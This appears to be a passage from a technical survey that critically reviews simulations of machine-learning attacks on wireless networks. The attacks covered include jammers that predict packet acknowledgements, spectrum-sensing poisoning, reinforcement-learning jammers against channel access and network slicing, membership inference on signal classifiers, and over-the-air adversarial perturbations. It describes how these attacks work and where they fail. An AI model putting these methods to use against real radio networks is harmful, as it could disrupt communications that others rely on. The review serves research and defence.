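The jammer failed to predict 16 of the 383 packets that would have arrived, a misdetection rate of 4.18 per cent. It also jammed 17 of the 117 slots without a successful packet, a false-alarm rate of 14.53 per cent. It therefore transmitted in 383 − 16 + 17 = 384 slots and wasted only 17 transmissions.

In total, 25 packets got through, for a throughput of 25 / 500 = 0.050. The jammer missed only 16, so the other 9 must have got through despite being jammed, presumably because random variation strengthened the signal or weakened the interference.

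The jammer's 17 false alarms may have been unavoidable. The same number of packets failed by chance on an idle channel, and the jammer had no way to foresee those failures. Erpek and colleagues do not report whether the false alarms and the failed packets fell in the same slots, but 16 false alarms remained when they moved the jammer much closer to the background source.

### Comparison with simpler jammers

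Erpek and colleagues compared the learned jammer with two others. A random jammer, which transmits in half of the slots, left a throughput of 0.383. A threshold jammer transmits whenever the power it measures in the current slot exceeds a fixed value. They tried thresholds from 1 to 9 and chose 3.4, which left a throughput of 0.140.

They chose a threshold of 3.4 because it minimised the larger of the two error rates, with 12.8 per cent misdetections and 12.6 per cent false alarms. This false-alarm rate is lower than the learned jammer's, but the two jammers' percentages have different denominators. The learned jammer's misdetections are a share of the 383 successful packets, and its false alarms are a share of the other 117 slots. The threshold jammer's percentages all correspond to whole numbers of slots out of 500, and some of them cannot be shares of a single class. For example, one threshold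 has a misdetection rate of 0.6 per cent, which is 3 slots out of 500, whereas 2 out of 383 would be 0.5 per cent and 3 out of 383 would be 0.8 per cent.

Converting everything to slots gives a fairer comparison:

| Jammer | Packets missed | Transmissions wasted | Throughput left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 16 | 17 | 0.050 |
| Threshold of 3.4 | 64 | 63 | 0.140 |
| Threshold of 1 | 0 | 71 | not reported |
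| Random, half of all slots | about 192 | about 58 | 0.383 |
| Every slot | 0 | 117 | not reported |

The last row is calculated from the counts above, not taken from the paper. The throughput of 0.140 supports the conversion because it means 70 packets got through, slightly more than the 64 the threshold jammer missed. The threshold results seem to come from a separate run, in which the transmitter sent 412 packets instead of 400, so small differences between rows mean little.

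In the corrected comparison, the learned jammer looks better at avoiding waste, with 17 wasted transmissions instead of 63. But learning was not necessary to do damage. With a threshold of 1, the jammer missed nothing. If packets survived jamming at the same rate as before, about 2.5 per cent, only around 10 would get through in 500 slots, for a throughput of about 0.02, less than half of what the learned jammer left. However, a threshold of 1 uses more power, because the jammer transmits in roughly 450 to 480 slots instead of 384.

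Learning increases the damage when the jammer can transmit only a limited number of times. The threshold jammer set to 3.4 transmitted about as often as the learned one but let through almost three times as many packets. The random jammer left a throughput of 0.383, but it transmitted in only 250 slots, so comparing it with the learned jammer overstates the benefit of learning. If it had picked 384 slots at random and blocked every packet in them, throughput would have been about 0.178.

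Even a perfect predictor could not have saved much power here. Because 77 per cent of all slots carried a successful packet, a constant jammer would waste only 23 per cent of its transmissions. Erpek and colleagues argue that constant jamming is easy to detect, but a jammer active in 384 of 500 slots is also conspicuous.

The threshold rule is also an odd choice of baseline. High power during the sensing period means the background source is active, which is when the transmitter stays silent. A jammer that responded to those readings would miss most packets. The threshold jammer missed few, so its readings probably included the transmitter's own signal, though the paper does not explain this. A jammer that transmits whenever the channel seems quiet would be a more natural baseline. If it recognised the background source perfectly, it would transmit in 400 slots, waste 17 of those transmissions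 and miss no packets. Erpek and colleagues do not report such a test, so the simulation cannot show whether a neural network was needed.

*Deep Learning for Wireless Communications* (Erpek, O'Shea and colleagues, 2020), a book chapter, repeats the experiment and adds a throughput of 0.576 at a threshold of 4.7. It presents this result as evidence that a poorly chosen threshold makes the attack much weaker. A throughput of 0.576 means 288 packets got through, but in the earlier results the jammer missed only 96 packets at a threshold of 4 and 150 at a threshold of 5. The figure would fit a threshold of about 8, where the jammer missed 284.

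### Limited power and greater distance

The network outputs a score that indicates how confident the jammer can be that a packet will arrive. Erpek and colleagues used this score to ration power. The jammer varies its power between half and full, using more in slots where it is more confident, and skips the least certain slots if its power budget is tight. The budget below is the average power per slot as a share of full power.

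| Power budget | Throughput left |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.766 |
| 20% | 0.428 |
| 40% | 0.170 |
| 60% | 0.094 |
| 80% | 0.066 |
| 100% | 0.050 |

Throughput under the learned jammer with a budget of 40 per cent was less than half of that under the random jammer with a budget of 50 per cent. Part of this advantage came from the learned jammer's option to use half power, which adds 5 units of interference at the receiver and on average is still enough to block a packet. The random jammer always used full power, so the comparison does not isolate the value of prediction.

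The 80 per cent row should match the last row, because without a budget the jammer transmitted at full power in 384 of 500 slots, or 77 per cent, which is below the limit. But 33 packets got through instead of 25, which suggests that differences of this size are weak evidence of an effect.

The jammer must be close enough to the background source to detect its signal and predict packets, and close enough to the receiver to block them. Erpek and colleagues varied one of these distances at a time and kept the other at 10 units.

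| Distance varied | Misdetection, by distance to source | Throughput, by distance to source | Throughput, by distance to receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 1.31% | 0.038 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 4.18% | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 15 | 5.74% | 0.054 | 0.208 |
| 20 | 13.58% | 0.114 | 0.436 |
| 24.1 | 21.93% | 0.182 | 0.558 |

Moving the jammer away from the source made its predictions worse, as expected if it was mainly learning to recognise that source. Moving it away from the receiver protected the packets far more, even though the misdetection rate stayed at 4.18 per cent. At 20 units from the receiver, the jammer adds only 2.5 units of interference on average, which gives an SINR of 10 / (1 + 2.5), or about 2.9, just below the 3 that the receiver needs. More than half of the packets survived at that distance. An accurate surrogate is therefore of limited use to a jammer that is too far away or too weak.

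### Stretching ten samples with synthetic data

Collecting 500 examples takes time, and the jammer does no damage while it listens. Erpek and colleagues therefore tried training it on ten real examples plus synthetic ones. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into synthetic examples with labels. The discriminator learns to distinguish these from the real examples, and the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator misclassifies as real. Once the GAN was trained, the jammer used the generator to make 500 synthetic examples.

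| Training examples | Misdetection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 real | 21.41% | 19.80% |
| 10 real and 500 synthetic | 10.71% | 7.62% |
| 500 real | 10.90% | 4.48% |

The synthetic examples halved the misdetection rate and cut false alarms by more than half, bringing the jammer's performance close to that of one trained on 500 real examples. Since both errors fell, the classifier itself must have improved, because a different threshold on the score cannot explain the change.

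The size of the improvement is less clear. The last row has the same number of real examples as the main experiment, but its error rates differ from the main experiment's 4.18 per cent for misdetection and 14.53 per cent for false alarms. A different threshold on the score could explain part of the discrepancy, since one error is higher and the other lower. The 2020 chapter reports that tuning reduced the larger of the two errors to 1.48 per cent, but then repeats the false-alarm rate of 14.53 per cent from the test. The 1.48 per cent may come from the training data. Runs that should be alike differ by up to ten percentage points, so a single comparison cannot establish how much the GAN helped.

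Ten examples also contain very little information. Each consists of ten consecutive readings, so if the jammer collects one example per slot, neighbouring examples share nine readings and all ten examples cover only 19 slots. The background source may have been active only once or twice in that time. A GAN can produce variations on its training examples, but it cannot supply traffic patterns that are absent from them. A different set of ten might have given quite different results, and Erpek and colleagues do not report how much the error rates varied between sets. They also give no throughput for a jammer trained this way.

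The time saved by using a GAN depends on how long the equipment takes to make each reading. Erpek and colleagues assume one reading per second, so collecting 500 examples takes 500 seconds, while collecting ten and training the GAN for 23 seconds takes 33 seconds. If a reading took a hundredth of a second, collecting 500 real examples would take 5 seconds, and the GAN would delay the attack. The GAN saves time only if each reading takes longer than about a twentieth of a second.

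### Conditions that favour the jammer

The jammer in these simulations hears every ACK. Erpek and colleagues justify this partly by noting that ACKs are usually coded so that they can be received even when the signal is weak. Missing a few at random might do little harm to the jammer's training, but a jammer that missed most of them would learn to stay silent. The distance results don't account for this problem, because the simulated jammer receives perfect labels even at 24 units from the receiver.

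The nodes also stay in fixed positions during each run. Even the scenarios that Erpek and colleagues describe as mobile only repeat the test at different distances. The channel's statistics, the background traffic and the transmitter's classifier do not change while the jammer learns, which takes more than eight minutes at one reading per second. The radio has only one channel, so it cannot switch to another. In the main experiment it does nothing to mislead the jammer, although Erpek and colleagues also test deliberate errors as a defence in the same paper. They describe how to extend the attack to several transmitters and receivers, but do not simulate this extension.

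### Busier traffic and a radio that retrains

A year later, in *IoT Network Security from the Perspective of Adversarial Deep Learning*, the same group (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) put the jammer and the transmitter farther from the background source, at about 18 units, and let four packets reach the source every five slots instead of one. The learned jammer reduced normalised throughput, the number of packets received as a share of the number that a radio could send by using every idle slot, from 96.43 to 22.70 per cent. This was a cut of about three quarters, compared with more than nine tenths in the first simulation. The greater distance from the source probably accounts for part of the difference, but the traffic changed too, so the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

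Prediction should be much more valuable on such a busy channel. The reported error rates fit a test with 112 idle and 388 busy slots, of which 108 carried a successful packet. A jammer that transmitted constantly would waste almost four in five transmissions, so a good predictor could save most of the jammer's power. However, Sagduyu and colleagues did not measure the advantage of learning in this setting. They report neither the jammer's error rates nor the results of a threshold or random jammer.

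The simulations also included a causative attack built on the same predictions. The transmitter retrains its classifier on its own experience, labelling a slot as busy if a packet gets no ACK. The jammer transmits only during retraining, so that the transmitter learns from false labels. Afterwards, the transmitter misclassified 53.10 per cent of idle slots as busy and 31.96 per cent of busy slots as idle, and normalised throughput fell to 46.40 per cent without any further jamming. The attack saves power because retraining is short, but the jammer has to know when retraining takes place.

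Sagduyu and colleagues report that 85 per cent of the retrained radio's transmissions succeeded, but their other figures imply a rate of around 30 per cent. By their error rates, the radio transmitted in about 50 idle slots and 124 busy ones. Their normalised throughput of 46.40 per cent means that about 52 of those 174 transmissions succeeded.

### Jammers that learn by trial and error

Later simulations let the radio choose among several channels, which makes prediction more useful to the jammer. On a single channel, a jammer with enough power can block every transmission by jamming all the time. If it can jam only a few of many channels, it has to predict which one the radio will use.

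Most of these jammers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually favours the actions that lead to higher rewards. Such a jammer learns directly which channel to jam, without needing to train a surrogate first and use it to plan an attack. Its model of the radio's behaviour is therefore implicit in its choices.

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Jamming Attacks and Defense Strategies via Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a radio with 16 channels, two of which were good in any slot. The good channels changed in a regular pattern, which the radio had also learned by reinforcement. It picked a good channel more than 85 per cent of the time even though it tried a random channel in a tenth of the slots. The jammer could observe and jam only one channel per slot, and it worked in cycles:

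1. It listens without jamming until it can predict the radio's choices.
2. It starts jamming, and the radio, which is still learning, begins to try other channels.
3. Once the radio's accuracy falls below 30 per cent, the jammer stops updating its own network, so that it does not learn from the radio's confused choices.
4. When the radio recovers, or after 2,000 slots at most, the jammer stops jamming, returns to its original network and retrains for 200 slots while the radio goes back to its old habits. It then attacks again.

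Under this attack, the radio's accuracy was 20 per cent or less about 80 per cent of the time, and most often around 10 per cent. Choosing channels at random would have found a good one in 12.5 per cent of slots, so the attack removed nearly all the benefit of the radio's learning. Jamming also made good channels look bad, and the radio adapted by exploring worse ones, which lowered its accuracy further. When the jammer could attack in at most 30 per cent of slots, the radio's accuracy was 34.6 per cent. A jammer that picked one of the 16 channels at random would hit the radio's channel in about 6 per cent of slots, so prediction makes a much larger difference here than in the single-channel simulation.

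Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar (2021), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Channel Access and Power Control*, dropped the assumption of a stable channel. Two transmitters, each with its own receiver, chose among four channels whose strength kept changing, and the jammer could block two at a time. The jammer reduced their combined data rate from 8.4 to less than 1.5. That was close to the rate under an ideal jammer that always knew the transmitters' channels, and far below the rate under random jamming. The jammer needed 20,000 slots of training, less than 5 per cent of what the transmitters had needed. Early in training, it did less damage than the random jammer because it spent some slots listening and others trying channels at random.

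Both simulations relax the assumptions about the number of channels and the stability of the channel, and the 16-channel simulation also relaxes the assumption that the radio never adapts. However, both jammers depend on better feedback about their victims' success than the ACKs in the 2018 simulation. The 16-channel jammer watches one channel at a time, but its reward depends on whether the radio succeeded, even on a channel the jammer was not watching. The four-channel jammer learns its victims' data rates by eavesdropping on their receivers' reports, which encryption could prevent.

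*Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Access in Cognitive IoT Networks* (2025) makes similar assumptions. Its jammer learns which channels to attack from a reward that rises as the victims' performance falls. The jammer targets only unlicensed radios, so it must tell their signals apart from those of licence holders, and it determines at the start of each slot whether a licence holder is active.

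Other simulations still use jammers that do not learn. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the jammer measures the total power on its current channel, compares it with a threshold, and then stays or moves to the next channel with fixed probabilities. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the jammer switches between a low and a high threshold depending on the outcome of its last attack. In both simulations, the radios learn instead. In the second, the transmitter cannot see which threshold the jammer is using and has to find out by trial and error which transmit power and signal format work best.

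## Simulations against other wireless decisions

An attacker who can predict when a radio will get a packet through can do more than jam the packet. The group that simulated the ACK-predicting jammer also used such predictions to stop a radio from transmitting at all. It later applied the same approach to a mobile base station that allocates its frequencies and to a classifier that decides which devices may use a network.

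### Making an idle channel look busy

In *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning*, Shi, Erpek and colleagues (2019) simulated an attacker that interferes with a cognitive radio's sensing at the start of each slot. Like the jammer, the attacker first trains a neural network to predict ACKs from its own power readings. Whenever the network predicts an ACK, the attacker transmits briefly during the sensing period. The radio then measures power on an idle channel, judges it busy and stays silent.

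Despite the name "spectrum data poisoning", this is an evasion attack and leaves the training data alone.

The nodes stand in the same square as in the first jamming simulation. On average, the background source's signal reaches the radio at 10 times the strength of the noise, and the attacker's signal at 5 times. Though weaker, the attacker's signal still misled the classifier. Of the 500 slots, 96 were idle, and without an attack the radio got 95 packets through, a normalised throughput of 98.96 per cent. The surrogate missed 4 of the 95 and raised 8 false alarms in the other 405 slots. Under attack, only 3 packets got through, a normalised throughput of 3.13 per cent, so the attacker stopped practically every packet it had predicted.

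The attack also needs little energy. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek, 2019) compares it with jamming the data phase, assuming that sensing takes 10 per cent of a slot and data 90 per cent. The jammer had enough energy to cover the sensing periods of all 500 slots but only 55 data periods. It jammed data in the slots in which it was most confident, which left a throughput of 41.67 per cent.

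This comparison favours the jammer. The surrogate predicted an ACK in only 99 slots, so the attacker that targeted the sensing period used about a fifth of the energy the jammer was allowed. Limited to that much energy, the jammer could have blocked about 11 packets, and throughput would have stayed near 88 per cent.

Neither paper tests an attacker that has learned nothing. Such an attacker could silence the radio by transmitting in every sensing period, using about five times as much energy as one with a surrogate. If it picked 99 slots at random, it would hit about a fifth of the packets and leave throughput at roughly 79 per cent, provided that each false reading affected only its own slot. As with the jammer, learning saves energy, but a simple rule that detected idle slots might have done as well as a neural network.

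The attacker also has little time, because it uses a power reading from the current slot and has to measure, predict and transmit before the radio finishes sensing. Sagduyu and colleagues ran the radio's network on a small embedded computer, where one prediction took 0.31 milliseconds, and they report a similar time for the attacker's. If sensing takes a tenth of the slot, the slot has to last more than about 3 milliseconds for the attack to work on such a device.

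### Corrupting the data used for retraining

A false reading at decision time affects the radio's next decision, and perhaps the few after it, because its classifier uses the last ten readings. False readings during retraining do lasting damage because the classifier is trained on them.

Sagduyu and colleagues simulated this causative attack too. The attacker assumes that the radio retrains at regular intervals and detects when by watching for changes in the accuracy of its own surrogate. It then transmits during the sensing periods of the retraining phase. The radio's training labels are correct in this simulation, so a corrupted example pairs a high power reading with the label "idle". The radio presumably learns from such examples that a channel with some power on it may be free.

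After retraining, the radio transmitted in 69 busy slots out of 390, compared with 2 out of 404 before the attack. Its own throughput fell only to 87.27 per cent, which includes 8 packets that got through on a busy channel. The attack may therefore do more harm to the traffic the radio is supposed to avoid than to the radio itself.

| Attack | Normalised throughput | Transmissions that succeeded |
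|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 96.94% |
| False readings at decision time | 3.13% | 75.00% |
| Jamming the data phase, limited energy | 41.67% | 40.82% |
| False readings during retraining | 87.27% | 60.76% |
| Retraining attack, then false readings | 2.72% | 75.00% |
| Retraining attack, then jamming | 37.27% | 25.95% |

In one place, the paper gives the last row's throughput as 5.45 per cent instead. The table's figure is probably right, because 96 packets got through after the retraining attack, and jamming 55 of them leaves 41, or 37.27 per cent of the 110 idle slots. Attacking the retraining first therefore adds little to either of the other attacks.

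The retraining attack did far more damage in the Internet of Things simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues, where it cut normalised throughput from 96.43 to 46.43 per cent. The positions of the nodes may explain the difference. The attacker's signal reached the radio at 2.5 times the noise and the background source's at about 3.1 times, which made the two hard for the radio to distinguish. In the square layout, the genuine signal was twice as strong as the false one. In the Internet of Things simulation, false readings at decision time reduced throughput to 8.04 per cent, while jamming reduced it to 22.70 per cent.

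Sagduyu and colleagues also simulated a radio that must give way to a high-priority user and waits two slots whenever it detects one. When the attacker predicts a successful packet, it replays the high-priority user's signal during sensing. This "priority violation" reduced throughput from 79.62 to 11.92 per cent. It needed 46.20 per cent fewer transmissions than ordinary false readings, because one replayed signal can silence the radio for several slots. It therefore produced few false readings, so it worked poorly against retraining, lowering throughput only to 74.23 per cent.

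### Jamming a base station that learns to share its frequencies

Network slicing divides the resources of one mobile network among services with different needs, such as video, large numbers of sensors, and machines that require very fast replies. The base station splits its frequencies into resource blocks, which it assigns to requests from user devices. Each request has a priority weight, a minimum data rate, a deadline and a duration. The base station's reward in each time slot is the total weight of the requests it satisfies.

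Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, simulated a base station that learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After every action, it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

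In this formula, r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α is 0.1, and the discount factor γ, which gives later rewards less weight, is 0.95. Suppose an estimate is 80, the base station serves a request of weight 4, and the best estimate in the next state is also 80. The reward plus the discounted next estimate is 4 + 0.95 × 80 = 80, so the estimate stays the same. If a jammer makes the request fail, r is 0, the sum is only 76, and the estimate drops to 80 + 0.1 × (76 − 80) = 79.6. Repeated jamming makes the base station's estimates for good allocations too low.

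The attacker can sense which blocks are free. When a transmission fails, the user device sends a short negative acknowledgement, or NACK, which the attacker can detect without decoding. The attacker cannot see the requests or their weights, so Shi and colleagues consider it impractical to predict the allocation. Their attacker keeps its own Q-table instead. The state is the set of free blocks, the action is a choice of blocks to jam, and the reward is the number of requests that fail as a result.

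Shi and colleagues' "surrogate" is one only in a loose sense, because the attacker learns which blocks are worth jamming and does not copy the base station's rule. There is therefore no fidelity to measure. The attacker also has to jam to learn, whereas the ACK-predicting jammer could train without transmitting.

In the main simulation, 30 devices each make a request about once every 20 slots, and the base station has 11 blocks. Without an attack, the base station's average reward was 3.032 per slot, compared with about 4.5 for satisfying every request. The attacker jammed up to five blocks at a time for 10,000 slots. Shi and colleagues compared this attacker with a random one and with a "myopic" one, which chooses the blocks with the greatest immediate effect and ignores later consequences. The table gives the largest drop in the base station's average reward, measured from when the jamming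 stopped.

| Blocks jammed | Learned | Myopic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.447 | 1.343 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.587 | 1.489 |
| 3 | 1.957 | 1.684 | 1.813 |
| 4 | 2.014 | 1.775 | 2.061 |
| 5 | 2.714 | 1.772 | 2.273 |

With five blocks, the learned attack removed about 90 per cent of the normal reward and the random attack 75 per cent. With four blocks, the random attack did slightly better than the learned one. Shi and colleagues report that learning increased the largest loss by up to 53 per cent, but that is relative to the myopic attack at five blocks, and the increase over the random attack was 19 per cent. The myopic attack did badly because it is deterministic, so the base station learned to work around it.

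The random attacker also had a handicap unrelated to prediction, because it chose from all 11 blocks, including those already in use, while the learned attacker chose only from free blocks, which the base station was about to assign. A comparison with an attacker that picked at random among the free blocks would better show what Q-learning added. In a smaller network with five blocks, the learned attack caused 18 per cent more loss than the random one when jamming one block and 29 per cent more when jamming two.

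Shi and colleagues stress that the damage continues after the jamming stops, because the base station has learned from false rewards. With five blocks jammed, the reward took 2,038 slots to return to normal after the learned attack and 1,202 after the random one. But they measured the reward as an average over the last 1,000 slots, all of which come from the attack when the jamming stops, so the average would need about 1,000 slots to return to normal even if the base station recovered at once.

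In that case, the average would rise in a nearly straight line, and the accumulated loss would be about 500 times the initial loss. For the random attack on five blocks, this gives 500 × 2.273, or about 1,137, compared with a published total of 1,141. For the learned attack, it gives 1,357, compared with 1,410. The base station therefore seems to have recovered almost immediately in both cases, with slightly more lasting damage from the learned attack. A slot lasts 0.23 milliseconds, so even 2,038 slots is less than half a second.

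The attack may also be hard to scale. With 11 blocks, each either free or occupied, the attacker's table needs 2^11 = 2,048 states, and each additional block doubles that number. Shi and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a neural network for larger systems.

### Finding out which signals trained a classifier

Some networks could recognise a device by its radio signal instead of a password. Each transmitter's hardware shifts the phase of its signal in a characteristic way, and the path to the receiver further changes the phase and power. A service provider can train a classifier on this "fingerprint" to decide which devices to serve. An attacker who knew which signals the provider had used for training might try to imitate them.

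Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2020), in *Over-the-Air Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Threats*, simulated an attacker that tries to infer whether a signal was in a classifier's training data. The provider trained its classifier on 8,000 signals, half from three authorised devices and half from others. Each signal had 32 features, a phase and a power reading for each of 16 bits.

The eavesdropper records each device's signal at its own antenna and infers how the provider classified the device from whether the provider goes on to communicate with it. It has no access to the classifier or to the signals as the provider receives them. The eavesdropper trained a surrogate on 1,000 signals labelled this way, and the surrogate was almost 100 per cent accurate. The task was easy, however, because all the authorised devices in the training data used one method of encoding bits (QPSK) and all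 the others used another (BPSK), so the surrogate only had to distinguish the two encodings.

The attacker then trains a second model, which takes a signal and the surrogate's class for it and estimates the probability that the provider trained on that signal. For this, the attacker needs some signals that it knows were in the provider's training data and some that it knows were not. Shi and colleagues assume the attacker has representative samples of both but do not explain how an eavesdropper would get them.

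Strictly, a "member" is a signal used in training, not a device, so a new transmission from an authorised device is a non-member even though it carries the same fingerprint as the training signals. Half of the 1,000 non-members in the test were of this kind, and the other half came from unauthorised devices that used the same encoding. An attacker who guessed would be right about half the time.

| Signals from authorised devices | Members recognised | Non-members recognised | Average accuracy |
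|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 85.71% | 91.52% | 88.62% |
| Weak | 62.72% | 91.29% | 77.01% |
| Strong, same phase shift as other devices | 85.71% | 57.70% | 71.71% |
| Strong, same power as other devices | 78.01% | 47.66% | 62.83% |

For strong signals, the attacker must have rejected at least 83 per cent of the new signals from authorised devices, even if it correctly rejected all 500 signals from unauthorised ones. Recognising devices therefore cannot explain the result on its own.

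It is less clear whether the surrogate contributed to the attack's success. Shi and colleagues attribute that success to overfitting, meaning that a classifier has learned accidental features of its training data. But the surrogate learned from the attacker's recordings, not from the provider's training data. It also classifies nearly every signal correctly, whether or not the provider trained on it, so its output can reveal very little about what the provider's classifier memorised.

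A more likely explanation is that the training signals differed from the later ones in some way the attacker could measure directly, such as power or phase. Shi and colleagues show that the attack cannot do better than guessing if both groups of signals follow the same distribution. They could have tested what the surrogate contributed by training the second model on the signals alone, but they report no such test.

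The accuracy also depends on nearly exact signals. In *Membership Inference Attack and Defense for Wireless Signal Classifiers with Deep Learning* (2021), a longer version of the study, Shi and Sagduyu added small random variations to each signal and averaged the attacker's scores over the altered copies. At the lowest level of variation, the share of members that the attacker recognised fell from 85.71 to 54.13 per cent. The simulation represents a device's fingerprint mainly by a fixed phase shift, so real hardware might add variations that the simulation leaves out. In *When Wireless Security Meets Machine Learning* (2020), Sagduyu, Shi and colleagues warn that simulated hardware and channels may not reflect real conditions, and recommend testing on actual radios after simulation.

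Shi and Sagduyu also report an accuracy of 97.88 per cent for an attack that used no surrogate. In this attack, the provider sends each device its classification score, and the attacker overhears the scores. All the non-members came from a single device, which was at another location and had contributed nothing to the training data. The attacker therefore only had to distinguish an unfamiliar device from 20 familiar ones, without having to separate old and new signals from the same device.

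## Channel studies and over-the-air tests of attacks built on surrogates

A jammer only has to add enough power at the right moment, and the exact shape of its signal hardly matters. An attacker that wants a signal classifier to return a particular wrong answer needs finer control. It transmits a weak signal, called a perturbation, so that the combined signal the target receives falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attacker can compute the perturbation on a surrogate, but a perturbation that works on recorded data may fail over the air, because the attacker and the target receive different versions of the same signal and the perturbation changes on its way to the target.

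### What the attacker and the target receive

A digital receiver turns a radio signal into a series of samples, each with an amplitude and a phase. Suppose a background emitter sends the sample x. In notation adapted from Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, the attacker and the target receive

r_a = h_ba · x + n_a

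r_t = h_bt · x + h_at · δ + n_t

- r_a and r_t are the samples received by the attacker and the target.
- δ is the attacker's perturbation.
- h_ba, h_bt and h_at are the channels from emitter to attacker, from emitter to target, and from attacker to target. Multiplying by h changes a sample's amplitude and shifts its phase.
- n_a and n_t are random noise at the two receivers.

The attacker sends nothing while it collects training data, so δ is zero. Its surrogate learns from r_a, and the target's classifier learned from r_t. If h_ba and h_bt differ, the two models' training data have different distributions, even though both come from the same transmitted signal.

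Once the attack begins, h_at matters too. If x = 1, h_bt = 1, h_at = 0.5 and there is no noise, a perturbation of −2 cancels the signal, since 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 0. If a reflection shifts the perturbation's phase by half a turn, h_at becomes −0.5 and the target receives 1 + 1 = 2, so the perturbation doubles the signal instead of cancelling it.

An attacker on an image classifier has neither problem, because it submits the altered image directly and the target receives exactly what the attacker computed. Papernot and colleagues had that advantage when their altered digits fooled commercially hosted classifiers 79 to 97 per cent of the time.

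### Channel effects on the surrogate

Kim and colleagues simulated an attacker that causes a cognitive radio to mistake a licence holder's signal for noise and transmit over it. The attacker has to cancel a signal, which is harder than making an idle channel look busy, where almost any added power will do.

The attacker has to learn the radio's classifier, so it records the emitter's signal at its own position and labels each recording by what the radio does next. If the radio transmits, it must have classified its input as noise. The surrogate is a small neural network that takes 16 samples and returns "signal" or "noise". Kim and colleagues assume the labels contain no errors, so the surrogate and the radio's classifier differ only in the inputs they learned from.

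In the simulation, signals weaken with distance and vary randomly because of obstacles and reflections. The emitter and the target stay 1 unit apart, while the attacker takes one of seven positions. The last column is calculated from the paper's formula, in which average amplitude is inversely proportional to distance raised to the power of 2.7.

| Position | Distance to emitter | Distance to target | Emitter's amplitude at attacker, relative to target |
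|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.5 |
| A3 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 6.5 |
| A4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| A5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A6 | 1.12 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| A7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The attacker can use the same surrogate at A1 to A4 because the attacker's distance from the emitter does not change. The farther the attacker was from the target, the more power it needed to reach its best success rate. Beyond that point, extra power made the attack less successful. In the example above, a perturbation of −2 cancels the signal, but one of −6 turns the received sample from 1 into −2, a stronger signal than before. An attacker that had the target's own classifier avoided this by finding the right power by bisection. Bisecting on the surrogate did worse than transmitting at full power, which suggests that the surrogate gave a useful direction but a wrong estimate of the distance to the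 boundary.

Positions A1, A5, A6 and A7 provide a more direct test of the surrogate because the attacker stays the same distance from the target. The highest success rate fell as the attacker moved away from the emitter. Kim and colleagues conclude that training surrogates on differently distributed inputs severely limits the attack, and that transferability is "neither readily available nor straightforward to achieve".

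Their results show that the attacker's position matters, but not that mismatched training data is the cause. At A5, the attacker's data follow the same distribution as the target's, so A5 would be the best position if mismatch were the main problem. A1 did better, even though its data match less well because the emitter's signal is far stronger there than at the target. A clear signal seems to have helped the surrogate more than one that matched the target's. Between A5 and A7, the signal becomes both weaker and less like the target's, so the simulation cannot separate the two effects.

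In most of these tests, the attacker also knew h_at and the exact input r_t, which a real attacker would not know. When it had to use its own recording r_a instead of r_t, its success rate dropped below that of the other methods and fell further as power increased. This is probably because the emitter's signal reaches the attacker and the target with unrelated phases, so a perturbation that would cancel the signal at the attacker may strengthen it at the target, even if the attacker has a perfect copy of the target's classifier.

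Giving the surrogate more hidden layers than the target made almost no difference. Attacks therefore still transferred between these two network designs, as they often do for images, and the difficulty came from the channels.

### Aiming a perturbation through an uncertain channel

Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, distinguish attacks by where the perturbation starts. With direct access, the attacker changes the classifier's input inside the receiver, as in attacks on image classifiers. In "self protect", a transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal to confuse an eavesdropper, so the two travel together. In "cover", a separate device sends the perturbation, which has to combine with the signal at the receiver.

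They simulated the first two against a modulation classifier, which recognises how a transmitter encodes its bits, and gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. Both attacks worked, but noise and small errors in timing and frequency at the receiver could seriously weaken the second. The transmitter also has to keep its message readable for the intended recipient, a constraint that doesn't apply to attacks on image classifiers.

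Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, simulated a separate attacker, again against a modulation classifier. The attacker knew the model and its training data, so it needed no surrogate. Using a method that Kim and colleagues had also used, it corrected for the channel by shifting each sample's phase in advance so that the sample would arrive as intended. For example, if the channel delays the phase by a quarter turn, the attacker advances it by the same amount.

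An attacker that knew the channel at the moment of transmission could do this at any distance with enough power. Sinha and Soysal compared it with an attacker that knew only how such channels vary on average and assumed that the receiver was 10 units away. The table gives each attacker's transmit power in decibels.

| Actual distance | Channel known | Only averages known | Error in power |
|---|---|---|---|
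| 1 | −24 | 4 | 28 too high |
| 4 | −7 | 4 | 11 too high |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 64 | 26 | 4 | 22 too low |
| 100 | 30 | 4 | 26 too low |

At 100 units, the second attacker used about one four-hundredth of the power it needed, and the attack failed. Misjudging the surroundings had a similar effect, because signals weaken faster with distance in some places than in others. Sinha and Soysal conclude that adversarial attacks are likely to fail without a precise estimate of distance.

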